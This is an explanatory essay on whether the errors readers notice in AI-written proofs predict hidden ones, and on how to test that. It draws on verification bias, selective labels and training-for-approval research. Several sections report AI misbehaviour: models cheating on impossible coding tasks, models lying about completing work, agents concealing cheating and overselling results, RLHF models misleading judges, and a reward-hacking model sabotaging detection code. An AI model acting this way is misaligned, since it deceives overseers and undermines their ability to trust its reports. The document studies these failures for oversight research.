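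## Are the mistakes people notice a fair sample of the mistakes that exist?

OpenAI lost three manuscripts to a sign error that somebody noticed. Errors that nobody has noticed are still in the collection, and they may be of a different kind. When our mathematician doubts the ten steps she cannot check because of the wrong sign in step 7, she treats the errors she can see as a sample of all the errors in the proof. Pollsters similarly treat the voters who answer the phone as a sample of all voters, and they get the wrong result if those who never answer vote differently.

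### Patients without a biopsy

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a quick scan detects a cancer. Only a biopsy can show for certain whether a patient has it. Because biopsies are unpleasant, doctors order one for every patient whose scan looks bad but for only one in ten of the others. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad scan, all biopsied | 80 | 90 |
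| Clear scan, biopsied | 2 | 81 |
| Clear scan, never biopsied | 18 | 729 |

Suppose a scan finds 80 of 100 cancers. The hospital learns who has cancer only from biopsies, which it gives to everyone the scan flags but to only one in ten of the patients with clear scans. The biopsies confirm 82 cancers, 80 of which the scan flagged, so the scan seems to find 98% of cancers. Statisticians call this verification bias, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct it. Here, the correction counts each of the two confirmed cancers that the scan missed as ten, which brings the estimate back to 80%. It works if the doctors did not choose which patients with clear scans to biopsy because of other signs of cancer that the records leave out.

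The bias can also make a test look worse than it is. In the same records, the scan appears to clear only 47% of healthy patients, when it really clears 90%.

A reader of a proof examines the steps that seem wrong and passes over those that seem fine, much as doctors might biopsy only the patients who seem ill. Her count of errors therefore leaves out any in the steps she passed over. If she can check those steps, she can recheck a sample of them and use its error rate to estimate how many errors she missed. She can't make this estimate for steps that nobody can check.

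Courts have a related problem with pretrial release, because they learn whether a defendant would come back to court only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A program that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for jailed ones, because the judge may have jailed them for something she saw in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The paper's partial remedy relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have jailed, and their behaviour gives some evidence of what the people the strict judge jailed would have done.

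A specialist who could check six of the ten hidden steps would help our mathematician in the same way. But the remaining four would probably be the hardest in the proof, so even the six the specialist checked would be an imperfect guide to them.

### Training for approval

In both examples, people miss things because of how they choose what to check. Training can add to the problem by changing which errors a model makes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) make this argument about AI systems that do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the model and focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

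The mechanism is simple.

1. A model produces some work, and people score it.
2. Training makes the model more likely to produce work that scores well.
3. If the people spot an error, the score drops, and the model becomes less likely to repeat that error.
4. If they miss an error, the work scores as well as correct work would, so training does nothing to remove it. If the error made the work more persuasive, training encourages it.

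The errors that survive are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose that checkable and uncheckable steps both have a 10% error rate, and that a round of training removes 90% of the errors on checkable steps but only 20% of those on uncheckable ones. The error rates fall to 1% and 8%. The next table adds a second round with the same percentage reductions, on the assumption that errors in different steps are independent.

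| Rounds of training | Error rate on legible steps | Error rate on uncheckable steps | Chance of an error in ten hidden steps | Same chance, estimated from the legible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 48% | 1% |

Before training, the visible error rate was a perfect guide to the hidden one. After two rounds, the visible rate had fallen by a factor of a hundred and the hidden rate by about a third. Someone who followed only the visible rate would think the proofs had become almost free of errors, when about half would still contain a hidden error.

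This doesn't make a wrong sign stronger evidence. The errors in the example are independent, so the mathematician should distrust the ten steps exactly as much after a clean page as after a bad one. A clean page is therefore no reassurance, which weakens the case of anyone who cites the nineteen good steps in the proof's favour, whichever of the two views they hold.

Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval in the usual way, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The judges had little time and the models were small, so the size of the effect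 may not carry over to a mathematician who spends a week on a proof by a much stronger system.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues list proving a theorem among the tasks with clear criteria, since experts reliably agree on whether a proof works. If a developer uses Lean to grade a model's proofs in training, an error in step 24 lowers the score just as much as one in step 7. If people or other models grade the proofs by reading them, the optimisation pressure applies again. A reader with only the finished proof usually doesn't know how the model was graded in training.

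### Errors that no reviewer would look for

Reviewers learn where to look from the mistakes that people make. Schneier and Sanders made this point about everyday errors, and Bowkis and colleagues extend it to research. They imagine an AI agent that designs a test of whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can read the file name and may behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may never check for it, even though anyone could fix it in a second.

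An unfamiliar error can be easier to see than a familiar one. A mathematician will notice absurd algebra at once but might miss a subtle, humanlike mistake. Strange errors are harder to find mainly when they are somewhere people don't look, such as a file name. In a proof, the error might be in a definition on page one that differs slightly from the standard one everybody assumes.

AI agents can also write far more than people can carefully review, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to review quickly will let more errors through. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in one day is an example of such a workload.

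### Tasks that cannot be done

If a task is impossible, testers know that any claim to have completed it is false, even if they could not have judged the work itself. They can therefore count every false claim of completion, not only the ones someone happened to notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when told not to, according to Anthropic's system card. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives rates of 45% and 37.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.6, and 37.5% and 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The newer Opus model was much better at obeying an instruction not to cheat but just as likely to cheat without one. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would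 be if each came from only forty attempts, so small differences between models may be chance.

The second result comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so someone who thinks failures are local could fairly point out that the 29% describes one task. Still, GPT-5.5 did worse on that task than the two earlier models, so progress elsewhere had not carried over to it.

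Impossible tasks are unusual, and a model that cheats when it has no honest way to pass may work honestly when it has one. But a model trying to prove a theorem can easily reach a lemma that is false or that it cannot prove. If it then writes that it has checked the remaining cases by computer, these results give the mathematician a reason to ask for the program.

### Work that looks better than it is

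In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which its researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using AI agents for long and difficult projects. He would often believe that a project was going well and later find that the model had accomplished much less than it had seemed to. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work, especially where the work is hard to check.

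In one case, several agents worked in parallel to improve a score, and he asked another model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One agent had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging model did not mention this, so he wasted time tuning the combined result. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it. In another case, a model wrote questions that were each meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions already contained the result of one step. The model showed him a neat sample without comment, then spotted the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

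As with the slips in ProofGrid, asking directly exposed some hidden errors, but it did not always help. When Greenblatt had a second model review the first one's work, the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. He found that reviewers' ratings correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

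This is testimony rather than measurement, from a skilled user who also talked to others. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks near the limit of what they could do, and says his way of using them makes such problems more common and more visible. He doesn't report how many projects went well, and in some cases he couldn't tell whether a model had failed to try or had been unable to do the work. He can describe only the failures he eventually discovered, which is also a sampling problem. His examples are valuable mainly because discovering the failures let him compare how good the work had looked with how good it was.

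He also made a forecast that fits the optimisation-pressure argument. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

The first part of the forecast got some early support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flaws in code unreported, an improvement in something people can grade. It also describes a tendency for the model to reason about how its outputs would be graded, which Anthropic considers worth watching although it seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. A model that never oversold its work could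 still make honest mistakes in step 24, and the mathematician would have one fewer warning sign.

### When visible errors exaggerate the trouble

The table of training rounds applies when graders punish the errors readers can see. If they reward something else, the bias can reverse. Suppose a computer grades only the final answer. Training then removes errors that change the answer and mostly ignores untidy notation. Notation slips might fall from 10% to 9% of checkable steps, while real errors fall from 10% to 2% of uncheckable steps. A reader who judged the uncheckable steps by the visible slips would be much too pessimistic.

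Training one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze-solving models to find correct paths helped it solve more mazes, but its written traces got worse. ProofGrid's strict checker rejected many good arguments over punctuation or grouping.

A wrong sign can be close to a slip of notation. If step 7 has a minus sign but the calculation continues as though it were a plus, the mistake is in the typing and the argument is fine. The mathematician can tell from the sign used in the next line.

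### How much skill carries over?

The conclusion depends on the example's invented figure of 20% for the share of errors that training removed on uncheckable steps. If training had removed 90% of them, as it did on checkable steps, the hidden error rate would also have fallen to 1%, and the visible rate would still have matched it exactly.

Researchers began to measure how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones by testing models on hard questions whose answers they knew but kept out of training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues did this with material ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. They compared the gain from easy training with the gain from training the same models on hard questions. If a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 70% after hard training and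 68% after easy training, then easy training has delivered 80% of the benefit. In their experiments, easy training usually delivered between 70% and 100% of the benefit.

Such training probably teaches a model little that is new. It may mostly prompt the model to use what it already knows. If so, the result is less reassuring about a step that needs a new idea.

OpenAI had reported a less encouraging result shortly before. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a weak model label the training data for a stronger one, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They measured

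performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

On ordinary language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 with a teacher no better than GPT-2. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve with correct labels, and almost never more than 20%. That task depends on judging quality, so it more closely resembles work without clear criteria.

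The two studies measured different things, and neither measured errors in proofs. But their figures illustrate how much the chance of a hidden error depends on how much of the improvement carries over. If 70% of the improvement in the example carried over, training would remove 63% of the hidden errors, and the chance of at least one error in the ten hidden steps would be about 31%. If only 10% carried over, the chance would be about 61%.

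By 2025 researchers were asking whether reinforcement learning on gradable problems, mostly mathematics and code, improved other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than twenty models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much at other tasks. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, however, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its general abilities.

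Familiarity with the subject mattered too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even with training problems from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer in the text that models first learn from, improved much only when the models trained on them directly. Training on gradable problems may therefore improve a model's reasoning more on an uncheckable step that relies on standard analysis than on one in a theory that hardly anyone has written about.

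Later that year, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues published *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which qualifies the optimistic result of 2024. They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, so "hard" meant hard for models, not for people. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. The earlier success may be partly due to questions that people consider hard but that are not hard for models.

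A defect learned on gradable work can also spread to other work, as the common-cause view would predict. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so little can be inferred about ordinary models from the 12% rate.

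All of these experiments needed an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this difficulty is fundamental, because nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can judge performance on it. They don't accept models' good writing as evidence that skills carry over to tasks without clear criteria, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers can train on those judgements. They suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict it or get better at judging the hard tasks.

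Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, and notes that people normally do both. When they can't judge the work, they can still study the process. He suggests automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using that research to test and improve ways of evaluating the rest. This plan suits mathematics better than most subjects because a Lean proof can settle whether a single step is correct long after the model wrote it, provided that somebody formalises the step as written.

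## What test would tell the two views apart?

To choose between the common-cause and local-failure views, researchers need cases in which someone has graded both the legible part and the hidden part of the model's reasoning. They can then sort the cases by whether the legible part, the hidden part, both or neither contains an error.

Somebody first has to settle the steps that readers couldn't check. In mathematics, Lean or a specialist may be able to do this. A chemist can check a model's arithmetic on paper and then carry out the synthesis it proposed. An economic analysis may contain sums that anyone can check and a forecast that only next year's figures can settle. A failed forecast is not always an error, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Researchers would therefore have to grade many forecasts together. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could supply hundreds of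 paired cases once people have examined them properly.

### How many cases would be enough?

The table below shows the probabilities under each view, using the two-state numbers from earlier. The last column shows how a single case changes the odds that the common-cause view is right.

| Errors found | Common-cause view | Local-failure view | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both parts | 0.1275 | 0.06 | 2.13 |
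| In the legible part only | 0.0725 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| In the hidden part only | 0.1725 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| In neither part | 0.6275 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

Most proofs contain no error and barely change the odds, so the evidence builds up slowly. To work out how slowly, one averages the logarithms of the factors in the last column, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. If the common-cause view is right, the average is

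0.1275 × ln 2.13 + 0.0725 × ln 0.52 + 0.1725 × ln 0.72 + 0.6275 × ln 1.12 ≈ 0.063

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 48 cases, because the log-likelihood ratios must add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. If the local-failure view is right, the same number of cases also brings the odds to about 20 to 1 in its favour.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot in a study this small. Of 48 proofs, about six should have errors in both parts if the common-cause view is right, and about three if the local-failure view is right. Roughly one study in nine would point towards the wrong view. Researchers would need about 130 cases for a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

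They would need many more if the connection were weaker. In the earlier variant, where the legible steps distinguish less well between the good and bad states, finding an error raises the chance of a hidden one to only 41%, and the average number of cases needed rises from 48 to about 415. Careless grading also raises the number. If graders misjudge one legible part in ten and one hidden part in ten at random, the original 48 cases become about 143.

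### Grading both parts fairly

Lean may check a different argument from the one on the page, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a method for grading proofs with Lean's help. It counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the Lean code faithfully translates the right step.

Lean can reject a proof even when the reasoning is correct. In *FATE* (2025), experts examined mathematically correct proofs that failed in Lean and found that the models had mostly cited library theorems that did not exist or misused the Lean language. *MathAdv* (2026) also finds that many failed Lean proofs start from a reasonable idea. Researchers should therefore count a hidden step as wrong only if somebody refutes it or finds a definite gap, and report the steps they could not settle. Leaving those steps out could bias the result, just as the hospital's estimate was wrong when it counted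 only patients who had had a biopsy.

They also have to separate errors from their consequences, by asking whether step 24 would be right if everything it relies on were true.

The people who grade the legible part should not know how the hidden part turned out. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show how much such knowledge can distort grading, at least when models do it. They collected solutions to difficult physics questions and asked other models to find the first false step in each. In one experiment, they told seven models that a solution's own wrong answer was certified correct. The models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had found the exact first error without seeing any answer, it passed the solution when told the wrong answer was correct.

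Yeadon and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving the models a false answer that contradicted a sound solution. The models then flagged errors 58 points more often, and 83% of the additional errors they reported were in a step in the middle of the reasoning. A mathematician who knows that a theorem's proof has failed might likewise start finding mistakes on its legible pages. The table would then show a connection that she had created herself. Graders can also notice a problem and excuse it. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a model identified that the steps of a solution were in reverse order but invented a justification for giving it full marks.

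Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to count errors that the model corrects or abandons. Yeadon and colleagues counted a false claim even if the model was only exploring, while *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) ignored mistakes that the model corrected itself. This choice can change the results greatly. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps led to which others in the chains of thought of three reasoning models. They found that 79.6% of wrong steps did not feed into the answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one. Another model judged the steps, so the percentages are approximate. They also measure only whether an error affected the answer, and an unused error can still be a sign of others.

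### How difficult problems mislead

Even perfect grading can give a misleading result if some problems are harder than others. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and within each half, errors on the steps people can check are independent of errors on the steps they cannot.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a legible error | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
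| Chance of a hidden error | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Chance of a hidden error after a legible one | 10% | 60% | 54% |

When we pool the easy and hard problems, a legible error appears to raise the chance of a hidden one from 35% to 54%. This happens only because 89% of the problems with a legible error are hard, compared with 50% of all problems. Among the hard problems alone, or the easy ones alone, a legible error doesn't change the chance of a hidden one.

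If the mathematician could not tell beforehand how hard the problem was, she is right to trust this proof less. She may also become more cautious about similar problems. But she has no reason to lower her opinion of the system, because its error rates on easy problems will be the same as before.

*Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for two models that solve geometry problems, correct solutions scored better than incorrect ones on all four measures of the intermediate work. The common-cause view predicts this result, but it would also happen if the incorrect solutions were mostly to harder problems.

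One remedy is to compare only problems of similar difficulty, perhaps judged by how often other models fail them. A defender of the common-cause view could object that this removes the common cause she has in mind, because hard problems may be what put a model into a bad state. I would settle this by asking what the reader knew before she found the error.

If a reader already knew that the problem was hard, researchers should compare it with other hard problems. Any connection that remains between errors on checkable steps and errors on uncheckable ones is the evidence added by the error she found. If she didn't know the problem was hard, the right figure for her is the one pooled across problems of all difficulties.

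### Training away the visible errors

Counting errors shows whether they occur together, but an experiment can show more about why. Researchers could train a model until it stops making one kind of error in steps people can check, such as wrong signs, and then see whether its hidden steps improve. The common-cause view predicts that they will, while the local-failure view predicts improvement only in hidden steps that involve signs. Researchers should also give a second model the same amount of training on something unrelated, to check whether any extra training would have helped.

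If people had graded the model's work during training, a lack of improvement would be hard to interpret, because the model might have learned only to hide its mistakes. A computer should therefore do the grading, and researchers should test the model on kinds of steps that the computer did not grade. They could also use ProofGrid's stability index to check whether the model's proofs agree better with its own judgements of single steps after training.

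*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest existing experiment. The researchers trained three small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding them only for saying correctly whether their own answers to mathematics problems were right. They trained other copies in the usual way, by rewarding right answers. The table shows how well each model then judged a different model's solutions, and how many problems it solved on average across six benchmarks.

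| Model size | Judging before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 46% | 62% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 55% | 66% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64% | 69% | 70% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models that had only learned to judge solved about as many problems as models that had learned to solve them. Training to solve improved judging less reliably, leaving one model no better at it and making another worse. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to judge recovered from these mistakes more often than the other versions.

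So a skill did carry over from one task to another, though much better in one direction than the other. This gives some support to the common-cause view. But Chen and colleagues graded only final answers, not individual steps, so their results don't show whether visible errors became rarer or whether hidden steps improved too. The models were also far smaller than those that write research proofs.

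### Running the same problem again

Difficulty cannot explain a difference between two attempts at the same problem by the same model. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Twenty attempts contain a visible slip, and thirty reach a different conclusion from the rest. If slips and conclusions vary independently, about six of the twenty attempts with slips should be among those thirty. With the two-state numbers, about thirteen should be. Researchers would need to compare attempts of similar length, because a longer attempt has more room for both kinds of error.

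This test takes little work because nobody has to grade the hidden steps. But it treats an unusual conclusion as a sign of error, and the majority can be wrong. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) proposes to improve reasoning by combining many attempts, keeping the steps that many of them share and dropping the rarer ones. That should remove occasional slips, but if the model applies a wrong rule every time, this method will keep the bad step.

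For the same reason, a negative result would be evidence only against a bad state that comes and goes between attempts. A permanent defect would affect every attempt, leaving no variation for the test to detect.

### Sorting errors by kind

Researchers could also record what kind of error appeared in each part. On the common-cause view, a wrong sign should also make missing cases and false lemmas more likely, whereas on the local-failure view it should mainly predict other wrong signs. The answer may well differ between kinds of error. That would be the most useful result for our mathematician, because she could then look up the kind she had found.

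Some errors seem more likely than others to predict problems elsewhere in a model's reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* describes a model that set up a completely wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73, which did not come from the working above it. A reader who finds such a jump has reason to doubt that the model's other results came from the calculations shown. She has no such reason if she finds only a misprinted minus sign that the next line ignores.

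Errors are hard to sort consistently, though. Yeadon and colleagues asked the annotators in their pilot study to name the type of each error, but about three-quarters of the labels fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped the question. Sorting also needs far more data. With six kinds of error, there are 36 possible combinations of a legible and a hidden error, and most would not appear in 48 proofs.

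### What existing data can show

The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied come closest to a table of paired cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reasoning | 83 | 24 |
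| No error in the reasoning | 0 | 130 |

Of the solutions with an error, 78% had a wrong answer, and none of the others did. The zero was guaranteed, because sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer, so the result supports the common-cause view less than it seems to. A paired case needs a hidden part that could be right or wrong independently of the legible part, and the answer doesn't qualify because it is a consequence of the reasoning.

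In 22 of the 24 right answers with flawed reasoning, the model had repaired or abandoned the error, made it in a side remark, or reached a conclusion that did not depend on it. In the other two, the model was lucky. In one of these, it had to count how many of a set of values were below 14, and it wrongly assumed that two of them were identical. They were about 11.79 and 11.85, so both were below 14 and the count was right.

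For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians spend more than 500 hours grading 1,860 individual steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the errors were the models' own. The mathematicians marked 42% of the steps as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions, or one in 18, were entirely correct. If errors were independent, the share would be far lower. At the three models' average error rate, only about one ten-step solution in 230 would be entirely correct.

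The errors therefore cluster, but the grading rule may be the reason. Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it was derived from an earlier mistake, as a strict competition judge would. In a ten-step solution, a single mistake in step 4 can produce seven wrong steps. To test the two views, someone could recheck which of the 780 wrong steps would be valid if their premises were true. They could treat the steps that needed the most expertise as the ones people cannot check.

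*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges who reject a flawed solution can identify its flaw. The dataset includes 648 arguments in which GPT-4 correctly judged whether a program worked. Experts found problems in 323 of them, so a correct conclusion was poor evidence of a sound explanation. But people or models planted many of the flaws in the dataset, and a planted flaw cannot share a cause with the model's own mistakes.

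One part of *FindTheFlaws* does contain unplanted errors. Experts labelled every sentence in 452 model-written arguments about surgery, law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. But the models had been told to argue for both answers to each question, so half of the arguments defended the worse answer. A model defending a false claim will probably make several false statements, however reliable it normally is, so finding flawed sentences clustered in certain arguments would not show that they had a common cause.

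### Putting the model between a novice and an expert

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than its supervisors but less than experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how non-experts supervise the model with some assistance and how researchers compare the results with those of expert supervision.

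In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Their explanation for the improvement is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest, which requires no skill at spotting errors.

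In experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4, Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from the forms of assistance they tried. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. But people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These studies measured whether people reached the right verdict, but did not record whether the mistakes a novice noticed tended to occur in the same answers as mistakes only an expert could see. Researchers could easily add this by having the novice mark every error in the parts he can follow before the expert grades anything. Each answer would then pair the novice's marks with the expert's, and researchers could collect hundreds of these pairs without waiting for a Lean proof or next year's figures.

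### Steps that nothing will grade

In a sandwiching experiment, experts can check the steps that the novice can't. Nobody our mathematician could ask can check her ten steps, and for steps like those, hidden errors may be related differently to visible ones.

Specialists together can grade somewhat more than any one of them could alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from the judgements of specialists who cannot say which answer is right but can each rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist, for example, might know only that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. With enough such judgements, researchers don't need to know the correct answer to every question, though they still need people who can rule out some answers.

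Researchers could also sort paired cases by how hard the hidden part was to grade. Suppose that a visible error raised the chance of a hidden one by 30 percentage points where a specialist could grade the hidden part in a day, by 20 points where grading took a month, and by 10 points where it took a year. This trend would not show that the effect almost disappears for steps that nobody ever settles, because those steps may differ from the graded ones in whatever made grading impossible. Where people have no agreed standard, as with the farmers' losses and the consumers' gains in the trade analysis, there may never be a verdict.
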